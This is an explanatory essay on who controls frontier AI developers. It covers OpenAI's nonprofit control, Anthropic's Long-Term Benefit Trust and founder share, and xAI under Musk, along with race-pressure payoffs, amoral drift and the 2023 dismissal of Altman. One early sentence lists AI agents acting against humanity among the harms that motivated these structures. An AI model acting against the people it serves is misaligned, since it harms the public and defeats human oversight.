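# Who controls AI developers, and whether it affects safety under competition

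## The developers, their owners and the question

A frontier developer is an organisation that builds AI models that are among the most capable. In December 2026 the main ones are the American-owned OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and a group of Chinese companies that includes DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. They make similar products and compete for the same customers and engineers, but very different people are in charge of them. A charity appoints the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trustees with no financial stake in the company elect most of the directors. Elon Musk controls xAI through his votes in the rocket company SpaceX.

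A developer's governance structure is the legal and practical arrangement of who owns it, who appoints and removes its directors, and what those directors must pursue. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, designed theirs with safety in mind. In *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, the law professors McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) trace these unusual structures to a worry that a company devoted only to profit will make unsafe choices whenever they bring in more money. The harms they describe range from bad health advice for a single user to weapons of mass destruction and AI agents that act against humanity. Much of the harm would fall on people who own no part of the company responsible.

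*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares the missions of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. All three companies promise, in nearly the same words, to benefit humanity, but the legal arrangements behind that promise differ. The question is whether those differences affect how safely developers behave, and how readily they accept regulation, under competitive pressure.

### Forms of ownership

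Directors hire and fire a company's chief executive and approve its largest decisions. The forms below differ in whose interests the directors must serve and who can appoint or remove them.

In an **ordinary for-profit company**, shareholders elect the directors, who owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. McDonnell and Rozenshtein explain that in Delaware, the legal home of most large US companies, the norm is to put shareholders' returns first when safety and profit conflict. But courts seldom second-guess business decisions, so managers who care about safety have a good deal of freedom to act on it.

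Under **nonprofit control**, a charity with no shareholders appoints the board of the company that builds the AI. The charity's directors owe their duty to its mission and must put any surplus back into it. They usually choose their own successors, so no investor can vote them out.

A **public benefit corporation** (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of the people its conduct materially affects. Shareholders still elect the directors unless another arrangement gives someone else that power. Anthropic, itself a PBC, conceded in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the form lets directors weigh the public's interests but does not make them directly accountable to the public.

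A **purpose trust** holds property to advance a stated aim rather than to enrich named people, and its trustees owe their duty to that aim. If the property is a special share with the right to elect directors, the trustees can choose a company's board but have no claim on its profits.

A **state-directed developer** is one whose main decisions a government can set through ownership, funding, law or party control, no matter who holds the shares. Its directors may have the usual legal duties to shareholders, but in practice they also answer to officials, who may want caution or want to beat another country.

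A developer can combine several of these. PBC status determines what directors must pursue, while nonprofit control and a purpose trust determine who picks them. OpenAI and Anthropic are both PBCs, and each has another body above the company. McDonnell and Rozenshtein put more weight on the power to pick directors, because a company can use its public benefit as a pretext and benefit corporation law will do little to stop it. xAI's history partly supports their view. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares developers' safety practices, xAI became a benefit corporation under Nevada law in April 2023, dropped the status in May 2024, and was still claiming it in court a year later.

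### Who owns the developers and who appoints their boards

| Developer | Type | Who owns it | Who appoints the directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PBC under nonprofit control | OpenAI Foundation 26%, Microsoft about 27%, employees and other investors 47% (October 2025) | The Foundation appoints all of them |
| Anthropic | PBC with a purpose trust; publicly traded since November 2026 | Founders, public shareholders, and business partners including Amazon and Google | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven; the founders' votes decide the other three |
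| Google DeepMind | Part of an ordinary for-profit company, Alphabet | Alphabet's shareholders | Alphabet's shareholders; its two founders have about half the votes |
| Meta | Ordinary for-profit company | Public shareholders and Mark Zuckerberg | Shareholders; Zuckerberg has most of the votes |
| xAI | Part of an ordinary for-profit company, SpaceX | SpaceX's shareholders, Musk among them | Musk |
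| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | For-profit in form; extent of state direction open to dispute | Private or public shareholders | Their owners, under a state with wide powers to intervene |

OpenAI began as a charity in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In October 2025, after almost a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it turned that subsidiary into a public benefit corporation (PBC), OpenAI Group. The charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the Group and can replace any of them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Accounts differ on whether anyone else can remove them. Delaware's attorney general described the power to appoint and remove directors as the Foundation's alone, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, but Not For Private Gain's *November update* interprets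 the right to remove them as shared.

The Foundation both controls OpenAI and owns a large stake in it. A tax filing valued that stake at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The Foundation's wealth therefore rises and falls with the value of the company it oversees. OpenAI may sell shares to the public in 2027, according to Dina's *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (2026).

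Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. According to the registration document for the sale, Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes a majority of the board, and a single special share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the remaining directors. The Trust's majority is currently four of the seven directors, according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*. Ownership of Anthropic is therefore largely separate from control. The founders own roughly a tenth of the company, based on the share counts Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, and public shareholders will never have more than 49.9% of the votes, however many shares they buy. The Trust's power may also have limits. The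 commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

xAI has the simplest chain of command. It merged with the social network X, and SpaceX then bought the combined company. Musk had 85.1% of SpaceX's votes before its shares went on sale, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026), and AFP's *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'* (2026) put the figure at more than 82% at the listing in June 2026. One class of shares lets him elect most of the board, and he elects the rest for as long as he has a majority of all votes, as the company disclosed in SpaceX's *S-1/A*. He is also chief executive and chairman, so he chooses the people who could dismiss him.

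Nasdaq classes both Anthropic and SpaceX as "controlled companies", which exempts them from some of its usual governance requirements. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors, according to a Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Ordinary investors cannot choose the board of either company. Trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic can choose most of its board, while one shareholder with a very large stake in SpaceX can choose its board.

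The Chinese developers are harder to classify. The Future of Life Institute labels DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud for-profit companies, as it does Meta, but that label describes their legal form. Whether they are state-directed depends on how much Chinese officials steer them, which shareholder records can't establish.

Comparisons of these companies rely on a small sample. Only OpenAI is under nonprofit control and only Anthropic has a purpose trust, so if either behaves unusually, the cause could just as well be its founders, staff or customers as its structure. Lévesque suggests a partial remedy, which is to use changes in structure over time. OpenAI has been a charity, a company with a cap on investors' profits, and a PBC, so researchers can compare it with its earlier self.

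### Safety conduct and willingness to accept regulation

"Safer" can mean two things here, and each needs separate evidence. Safety conduct is what a developer does about risk: testing, safeguards, disclosure, delay and keeping its own commitments. Willingness to accept regulation is how it responds to binding rules, such as whether it supports or fights a bill, what it pays lobbyists to ask for, and whether it complies once the bill is law.

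Alder and Birch are two hypothetical developers. Alder delays a new model for two months to test it and publishes the results. It then pays lobbyists to defeat a bill that would make every developer do the same, because it expects the regulator to write bad tests. Birch releases its model after a week of hurried checks, while its chief executive asks legislators for a licensing system. Alder does well on safety conduct and badly on regulation, and Birch does the reverse.

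Neither record reveals much about motive. Birch may sincerely want rules that would let it slow down without falling behind, or it may hope that licences will keep out smaller competitors. Alder's testing lowers the risk only from Alder's models, whereas a law would cover both companies.

### Race pressure

Race pressure is the incentive to move faster or take more risk because a rival may get ahead. It can lead two developers to a result neither wants.

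Suppose Alder and Birch are each building a system worth 100 to whichever finishes first and nothing to the other. Each can be careful or hurry. At equal speed they have even chances of winning, but if only one hurries, it wins nine times in ten. Each developer that hurries also adds a 20% chance of an accident that destroys the prize for both. On average, they can expect the following:

| | Birch is careful | Birch hurries |
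|---|---|---|
| **Alder is careful** | 50 each | Alder 8, Birch 72 |
| **Alder hurries** | Alder 72, Birch 8 | 30 each |

If Birch is careful, Alder gets 50 by being careful too and 72 by hurrying. The 72 is a 90% chance of a prize worth 100, cut by a fifth for the risk of an accident. If Birch hurries, Alder gets 8 by being careful and 30 by hurrying. So Alder does better to hurry whatever Birch does, and the same is true for Birch. Both hurry and get 30, though both would have preferred the 50 they would get if both were careful.

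Two forces are at work in the example. The first is the contest effect, the incentive to win the private prize for finishing first. If Alder hurries while Birch is careful, Alder's chance of winning rises from 50% to 90%. The second is the hazard externality, which arises because a developer bears only some of the danger its speed creates. An accident caused by Alder also ruins Birch and may injure members of the public, whose losses are not included in the table.

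If Alder did have to count those wider losses, at 150 per accident, hurrying against a careful Birch would bring it 42, less than the 50 from being careful. If Birch hurried, Alder would expect to lose 22 by being careful and 30 by hurrying. Alder would therefore be careful whatever Birch did, and the same holds for any loss above 110.

Ownership could matter here, since a charity or a trust might consider harm to the public when shareholders would not. But if only Alder's owners consider that harm, Birch still hurries. The chance of an accident falls from 40% to 20%, and Birch nearly always wins if there is no accident. A common rule, one that binds every competing developer, would make both careful and leave each with 50 instead of 30.

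These numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. If a developer that hurried alone won only 60% of the time, being careful would be the better choice whatever the rival did, even without a rule or a public-spirited owner. The outcome in practice therefore depends largely on how much of an advantage speed gives. McDonnell and Rozenshtein expect a considerable one, because they think investors put money more readily into companies that promise higher profits, and engineers, even those who worry about the risks, want to work where the most advanced systems are.

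Anthropic's plans follow the same reasoning. Mowshowitz takes its registration document to mean that it will accept embedded evaluators, outside assessors with ongoing, employee-like access to its models and safety practices, whatever its rivals do. On this reading, Anthropic will not adopt pacing alone, because it thinks pacing is useful only if the whole industry does it. Pacing means deliberately advancing AI capabilities more slowly than is possible, so that safety work can keep up. A developer loses little ground in the race by accepting an evaluator, but it could lose the lead by slowing down.

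### Four views

OpenAI and Anthropic built their structures on the view that developers are safer when their ownership protects their mission. On this view, directors who do not owe their seats to investors can turn down profit when safety requires it. Lévesque and other critics hold that ownership matters little once developers compete. All the developers need enormous sums to train and run their models, and Lévesque argues that they all end up choosing money over mission when the two conflict. Another camp wants states to direct development, because its members think that private companies should not decide the course of such a dangerous technology and that a government can order a halt no company would choose for itself. Others believe that only rules that bind everyone matter. They say that if a careful developer just loses its place to a hasty one, governments should require care of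 all developers at once and worry much less about who owns them.

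## The case that mission-protecting ownership makes developers safer

Founders and investors usually share control of a technology start-up. OpenAI and Anthropic gave much of that control to outsiders whose job is to protect a mission. The legal scholar Gad Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, calls this "aligned structuring", meaning a division of control and profits that aims to put the public interest ahead of profit in decisions about AI. Weiss doubts that it works. Its supporters argue as follows:

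1. Safety sometimes costs revenue.
2. Directors who answer only to shareholders will tend to choose the revenue.
3. Directors who owe their seats to a body with no financial stake can refuse it.
4. Developers with such directors should therefore be more cautious than similar developers without them.

Governments could instead require caution by law, but McDonnell and Rozenshtein give several reasons to doubt they will do this well. Regulators know less about AI than the companies do and may come to adopt the companies' views. Research can move abroad. Governments that want AI for their armed forces may not wish to restrain it at all.

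Few people dispute that safety sometimes reduces revenue. Tests delay sales, safeguards turn away some paying customers, and an unreleased model earns nothing from the public. Safety can also be profitable. A bank won't buy a model that leaks its records, so even a company that cares only about profit will fix the leak. The argument is about dangers that customers won't pay to avoid, either because they can't see them or because the harm would fall on other people.

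The claim about directors chosen by shareholders is more open to dispute. Weiss thinks the legal pressure on them is slight because courts already allow directors freedom, start-ups can ask investors to promise not to sue, and investors in Silicon Valley seldom sue, since it would damage their reputations. If these directors still choose revenue, it is more likely because they want it themselves or because shareholders could replace them. New legal duties do little about either problem, but having a disinterested body pick the directors could help with both.

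Independence from shareholders allows directors to refuse a dangerous but profitable decision, but doesn't guarantee that they will. Weiss separates a conflict problem, in which directors see a danger and accept it for the money, from a competence problem, in which they fail to see it. Outside directors with no financial interest have less of a conflict, but they usually know less about the product than its founders do, so they may miss more dangers.

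Outsiders also face pressure that doesn't come from votes. Those who supply a developer's money, computing power or expert staff can threaten to withdraw them. Weiss argues that even directors who want only what is good for society may give in if the company would otherwise fail. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he returned within days.

Disinterested directors therefore remove one motive for taking risks, but how much that changes a developer's conduct depends on what the directors know and how much pressure they can withstand.

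### Contract failure

The economic theory behind the argument comes from the legal scholar Henry Hansmann. His *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980) asked why nonprofits exist in some lines of business and not in others. He attributed this to contract failure, which occurs when buyers can't judge the quality of what they pay for, so a seller can cut corners and keep the savings. Buyers may then prefer a seller who is not allowed to take profits and so has less to gain by cheating them. For example, a donor who pays a charity to feed strangers abroad can't check that the food arrived, and a family may find it hard to tell how well a nursing home treats a confused relative.

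Suppose that skipping a month of tests would save Alder, the hypothetical developer, an amount *s*, and that no customer would notice. The people in charge can keep a share *k* of the saving, and they value their conscience and reputation at *c*. They skip the tests if

*k* × *s* > *c*.

If *s* is $10 million and *c* is $3 million, an owner who keeps the whole saving skips the tests, while a charity's director, who isn't allowed to keep any of it, runs them. A ban on taking profits works by reducing *k*, so it won't lead a director to run the tests if their *c* is zero or they don't realise that the tests matter.

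Part of this argument fits AI well, because a business that buys access to a model can see whether its code runs, but not how hard the developer looked for dangerous abilities before release. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well these companies are governed because they have to publish so little.

Hansmann's theory of contract failure explains why buyers who want quality but can't verify it prefer nonprofits. It fits less well when the victims are not the buyers. A customer who knew exactly how likely a model was to help a terrorist might buy it anyway, since the attack would probably hit somebody else, and would have no reason to prefer a nonprofit. A cautious AI developer therefore can't count on wary buyers to keep it in business and has to win customers with its products.

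OpenAI and Anthropic are both allowed to make their investors rich. The restraint applies instead to the body that picks each company's directors. The theory therefore supports the premise about the motives of that body's members, but it gives much less reason to expect the same restraint from executives and staff who own shares.

### OpenAI since October 2025

Charity law partly makes up for the missing buyer. Delaware's attorney general represents the people a charity is meant to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI's original plan would have ended the charity's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, pressed the company to keep the charity in control, and both set conditions before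 agreeing not to object. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lists Bonta's conditions. It was part of a deal that settled his investigation of the company, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

The OpenAI Foundation's power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors comes from a special class of shares, Class N, not from its 26% stake. As long as the Foundation holds Class N, the Group also needs its written approval to change the company's mission, sell the business or create most other kinds of shares that elect directors. The Foundation could sell its entire 26% stake and keep these powers. Its board could also decide to give up Class N.

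The Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI, so if skipping tests raised OpenAI's value by $10 million, the Foundation would be $2.6 million richer. Its directors are not allowed to keep that money, but they can want it for the Foundation's charitable work. A director could sincerely believe that the work funded by an earlier release would do more good than the release put at risk. The argument for disinterested control therefore only partly applies to OpenAI, because the Foundation has a claim on the profits even though its directors do not.

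On safety and security issues, the memorandum requires the Group's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns or any other interest. Under ordinary benefit corporation law, directors must balance these, so the condition adds a protection. It partly answers an objection from Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (Frazier, 2025). Hedley argued that OpenAI had an enforceable duty to put the public's interest over profits and would lose it under the plan of May 2025. On other matters, the directors still balance interests. The memorandum does not define a safety issue, so a dispute over a launch could begin with whether the launch is one.

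Hedley and his co-signers also objected that the plan dropped the old limit on investors' profits. Weiss thinks such limits achieve little. Large technology companies often invest to get early access to a developer's models, and a cap on returns doesn't change that motive. A cap can even discourage caution, because investors who won't share in later gains have less reason to give up money now for a safer company.

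Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal plan for managing severe risks, a group of staff assesses a model and recommends safeguards, and then Altman, the chief executive, or a designated substitute decides whether to release it, as Stokel-Walker explains. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee sits above them and can require more safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The memorandum also calls for a contract that gives it an "effective approval right" over the Group's safety and security actions.

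Many people sit on both boards. Aprill told Stokel-Walker that with so much overlap, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The attorneys general required at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, to be off the Group's board within a year. Kolter is not on it, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and is a non-voting observer at the Group. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their duty to the mission, given by the Group's own compliance chief and outside lawyers.

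Bonta's office kept some means of enforcement. The Foundation must give the office 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control or mission, or to a cut in the Foundation's own power to appoint directors. The office can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to study the change, and it can take a dispute to court in San Francisco. But these provisions don't give the office a vote on structural changes or require OpenAI to tell it about a disputed release.

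### Anthropic's trustees and founders

Anthropic separated its overseers, the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, further from its profits. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the company's outside lawyers, who drafted the Trust, trace it to the founders' belief that AI may soon become immensely powerful. The Trust's one special share, Class T, carries no right to profits. The trustees hold no Anthropic equity, according to the company's announcement of the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve (Anthropic, 2026). In the formula above, *k* is close to zero for both the trustees and the Trust.

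The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. The founders helped select the original trustees. Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that this could either protect the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence, and he called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". According to Lichtenberg, four of the five seats were occupied in late October 2026. Besides Bernanke, the trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If he is right, Anthropic has dealt with the conflict problem Weiss describes better than with the competence problem.

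The founders jointly own a company that holds 50.1% of the votes, enough to decide the three board seats that the Trust doesn't fill. Lichtenberg explains that the company's single special share carries no right to profits and that new stock can't dilute it, so the founders keep control even if they give away nearly all of their own shares. If most of them can't agree on how to vote the special share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as those of public shareholders. The share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders still in their company.

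After that, Anthropic's board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to the Reuters report in KSL. Companies once used staggered terms to fend off hostile takeovers, because a buyer can't replace the whole board in one year. The Trust's share doesn't expire, so Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run the company once enough founders have left.

Until then the founders could be the Trust's main rivals for power. A few weeks before the share sale, the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026) examined the company's charter in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. Under the version then in force, Anthropic could convert the Trust's share into an ordinary one only if the Trust and large majorities of several classes of shareholders agreed. The blogger found nothing in the charter that let shareholders override the Trust, and inferred that any way of dissolving it must be in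 the trust agreement, which was then unpublished. Anthropic planned a new charter for the sale, with Class E shares that would let employees vote on a limited set of matters. Mowshowitz's conclusion that founders and employees together can overrule the Trust applies to this newer arrangement.

Accounts also differ on what the Trust can do day to day. According to a Wall Street Journal report in Bilanz, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the Trust can stop company decisions. But loops describes a less direct power. Anthropic had to warn the Trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, presumably so that the Trust could get its directors to block them.

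Anthropic's prospectus does not clearly identify who makes the final decision on whether to release a powerful and possibly dangerous model. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement that the board make that decision.

### A disputed release

Suppose that the chief executive of each company wants to release a model that the safety staff think too dangerous. Several bodies could stop it:

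| Company | Who could stop it | By what step | Who could overrule or replace them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee | Orders a halt or more safeguards | The Foundation's board, which controls the committee's membership |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Group's board | Overrules or dismisses the chief executive | The Foundation's board, which can replace the directors |
| OpenAI | The Foundation's board | Replaces the Group's directors | No shareholder; a court could enforce the attorneys general's conditions |
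| Anthropic | Board of directors | Overrules or dismisses the chief executive | The Trust for four seats, the founders for three |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Replaces the directors it elects | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's account |

If OpenAI's safety staff opposed a release that Altman wanted, he could go ahead, because their recommendation doesn't bind him. Their best hope would then be Kolter, whose committee could order a halt that Altman could not lawfully ignore. Kolter may attend the Group's board meetings and must receive any safety information that its directors receive, but he still depends on what the company tells its board. Altman could also try to persuade the Foundation's board to put other people on the committee. Most of the directors he would have to persuade might also sit on the Group's board and have heard the commercial case for the release.

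That board would find it harder to abolish the committee's power than to replace the committee's members. OpenAI promised California that the committee would keep its authority to halt releases, so Bonta's office could sue if the company took that authority away. But the office might learn of the dispute too late to prevent the release, because its regular meetings with senior people at the Group are quarterly.

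At Anthropic, the staff would first need a director to take up their case. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both hold seats that the Trust fills. If they persuaded the other two directors the Trust elects, the four could outvote the three it does not elect, who include the chief executive, Dario Amodei.

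In early October, loops wrote that one of the Trust's four board seats had been vacant since May 2026, leaving three directors on each side. The charter at the time let the chief executive break ties unless he had a conflict of interest in the vote. If the vacancy and that rule were both still in place after the share sale, Amodei could have won a tied vote on his own release.

The Trust could respond by filling the empty seat or replacing directors who had sided with Amodei, but it would have to learn of the dispute and find suitable people in time. A majority of the founders could also decline to re-elect Amodei to the board if they agreed with the safety staff. If they agreed with Amodei, they could seek employees' support against the Trust. A staff that cared about safety would then protect the Trust, while one that expected to grow rich from the release might not.

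OpenAI has the clearer mechanism for stopping a model, because a named committee has written authority to do so. But the board above that committee shares members with the business and oversees a very large holding of its stock. Anthropic's trustees are more financially independent, but they have to act through directors, and the prospectus contains no equally explicit rule for a dangerous release. Combining OpenAI's committee with Anthropic's trustees would fit the argument for disinterested control better than either structure does now.

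Both arrangements do more than ordinary shareholder control, which does not guarantee anyone outside the company the power to object. They could also do harm if people trust them too much. McDonnell and Rozenshtein warn that unusual structures may give regulators a false sense of security and weaken government oversight.

### The race to the top

Even a trust that works perfectly makes only one developer careful, and its rivals may still hurry. Anthropic's answer is a "race to the top", in which a careful developer at the frontier also raises its rivals' standards.

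A developer with mission-protecting ownership could make its rivals safer in several ways. When a leading company uses a safeguard and still sells its product, rivals find it harder to claim that they can't afford to do the same. Customers and engineers who care about safety can move to that company, so competitors must keep up or lose them. Legislators can also turn a practice that already works into a legal requirement. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) says the company aims to make AI safety "a universal practice backstopped by law". Rivals have little reason to copy a company with weak models, and Anthropic uses this to justify building a technology it considers dangerous.

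Safety frameworks, published plans that tie a developer's safeguards to its models' abilities, are the usual example. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The order fits Anthropic's argument, but imitation was probably not the only cause, because the British government was also pressing developers for safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023.

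A serious objection is that rivals will copy the easy practices and skip the demanding ones, while the careful developer speeds up the race by staying near the front. In the earlier example, Birch gains 22 by hurrying against a careful Alder, so Birch would slow down only if Alder's example reduced the payoff from hurrying by more than 22. Publishing a framework would reduce Birch's payoff by far less than that, so Birch can match Alder's documents and still hurry.

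Anthropic's own plans partly support the objection. Mowshowitz reads the registration document to mean that the company's central business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A developer that believes this can't let itself fall far behind, even if its trustees are careful.

Anthropic can reply that its rivals would race without it. If it left, frontier development would lose a careful competitor and might slow only slightly. Practices that demand little of a developer can also make more demanding ones possible. For example, embedded evaluators could check whether companies were actually slowing down, and a common rule on pacing would need such checks.

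The reply is more convincing for testing and disclosure than for delay, which Anthropic itself wants the whole industry to undertake together. It also gives ownership a smaller role than the rest of the case does, since Google or xAI could copy Anthropic's tests without changing who appoints their directors. The Trust would matter most if rivals refused to follow and Anthropic's executives were tempted to drop an expensive safeguard, because the trustees could then replace a majority of the board without losing any money of their own.

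## The case that ownership matters little once developers compete

The view that ownership matters little starts from the resources developers need no matter who controls them. If Anthropic's trustees replaced most of its board, the new directors would still need investors to pay for the next model, engineers to build it and data centres to train it.

People who think ownership matters little expect competing developers to behave alike whoever owns them, but they disagree about whether that behaviour will be good. Pessimists think every ownership structure drifts towards profit, because a frontier developer needs people who want a return. Optimists think ordinary companies already have good reasons to be careful, such as lawsuits and their reputations, so control by a charity or trust adds little.

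Anthropic raised $13 billion in a single funding round in September 2025, according to figures Lévesque collected, and still made an operating loss of $1.26 billion in the first nine months of 2026. OpenAI's 2024 projections implied a loss of $14 billion in 2026.

### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use "amoral drift" to mean public companies' tendency to shed their social commitments over time. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains their theory and adapts it to AI.

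Suppose a company gives up some profit to keep a river clean, and a bidder who would pollute the river offers shareholders more than the current price. Most shareholders may dislike pollution, but none expects to decide the outcome. A shareholder who would pay $10,000 to save the river, and has a one-in-a-million chance of casting the deciding vote, values that chance at one cent and takes the higher price. Directors who foresee such a bid may pollute the river themselves to keep control. Some directors also wrongly believe that the law requires them to maximise the share price, so they may pollute the river even without a bidder.

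OpenAI and Anthropic both made it very hard for a bidder to buy control. The Harvard chapter argues that they were guarding against the wrong people. It is more worried about "superstakeholders", the employees and suppliers who own large stakes in a developer's future profits and whose work it can't do without. They can cause drift as follows:

1. A young developer can't afford scarce engineers and computing power in cash, so it pays for them partly with shares.
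2. The engineers and suppliers now stand to gain from risky growth. People on a plain salary would care more about the company's stability.
3. The board makes a decision that threatens the value of the shares.
4. The engineers and suppliers threaten to withdraw what they provide.
5. The board gives in to save the company, and may lose its seats as well.

Several groups can make such a threat without having a vote:

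| Who | What the developer needs from them | What they can threaten |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers and researchers | Rare skills | To resign together and join a rival |
| Large technology companies | Computing power and money | To cut off the servers or hire the staff |
| Investment funds | Money for new models and for buying employees' shares | To withdraw their offers |
| A popular chief executive | The confidence of staff and investors | To leave and take the staff along |

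Even completely unselfish directors may give in to the threat of a staff walkout. Suppose the board of Alder, the hypothetical developer, wants to replace a reckless chief executive. It values replacing the executive at 100 if the staff stay and 0 if they leave, and it values keeping the executive at 60. The board will back down if it thinks the chance of a walkout is above 40%. If the staff would carry on the same work at a rival with no mission, a walkout could be worse than 0, and the board would back down at a lower chance of one.

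Anthropic's structure doesn't remove this problem, since its employees own shares and two of its large investors, Amazon and Google, are technology companies. The Harvard chapter also argues that probably no one would sue lax trustees. Anthropic's lawyers say the company and some large, long-standing shareholders can sue the trustees. But shareholders have little reason to sue over an unsafe but profitable release.

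The chapter considers two remedies. A developer could give employees more shares if it met safety targets, but safety is hard to measure, and shares that vest in three years won't deter work that causes harm decades later. The developer could also pay employees in cash raised by selling bonds that it would not have to repay if it kept to its mission, but few investors want to buy such bonds.

The theory assumes that superstakeholders care more about their shares than about safety. Some don't, and they can demand caution by making the same threat to leave. Anthropic's founders were OpenAI employees who left. How a workforce uses its power therefore depends on who is in it. The main example of a workforce using that power is OpenAI's.

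### OpenAI, from charity to crisis

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity that relied on donations. Its founders came to believe they needed far more money to compete, so in 2019 they created a company that could sell shares. The company capped investors' profits at up to 100 times what they put in. OpenAI advised investors to treat their money as something like a donation, and the charity's board stayed in charge.

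Employees moved from OpenAI's charity to its new company and received shares. Microsoft invested $10 billion in early 2023, much of it probably as computing credits. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers. By late 2023, a board with no shareholders was overseeing employees who stood to gain a great deal from growth.

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, describe the next five days. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, quit within hours. By 18 November, the press reported that the board wanted both men back under pressure from investors and employees, but the next day it named another interim chief executive. On 20 November, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would run a new research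 lab there. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees threatened to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. Microsoft had promised them all jobs. By 22 November, Altman was chief executive again, and of the directors who had voted to remove him, only Adam D'Angelo still had a seat.

The employees had money at stake. During the crisis, investors were pulling out of a deal to buy employees' shares and considering whether to value OpenAI's shares at zero. The deal closed in February 2024 and valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who voted to dismiss Altman, estimated his stake at about $7 billion in May 2026, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

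Sutskever changed sides within days. He testified that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Alder's board faces the same choice in the example, and a director could choose to save the company without thinking about money. The Harvard chapter describes its account of people's motives as speculative.

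### What the dismissal was about

Many people took the crisis as proof that financial interests had overridden safety. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* blamed "raw money power" for the board's collapse. Fortune (2025) linked Altman's dismissal to concerns about his communication with the board, "particularly regarding AI safety".

An outside review by the law firm WilmerHale came to a different conclusion. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents for a committee of OpenAI's new board. According to the summary OpenAI published, WilmerHale found that the old board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of worries about unsafe products, security, money or the speed of OpenAI's work. It found that the board had the right to dismiss Altman but that his conduct did not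 require it to. It also found that the directors acted in a hurry, gave important stakeholders no warning and did not expect to destabilise the company.

The review is imperfect evidence, because the committee that commissioned it belonged to a board formed as part of Altman's return, and the company released only a summary, which Fortune (2024) found short on explanation. But sworn testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in 2026 supports much of it. Helen Toner, a former director, said there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Sutskever confirmed writing a memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, complained of Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial,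 former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman told the court he was honest and trustworthy.

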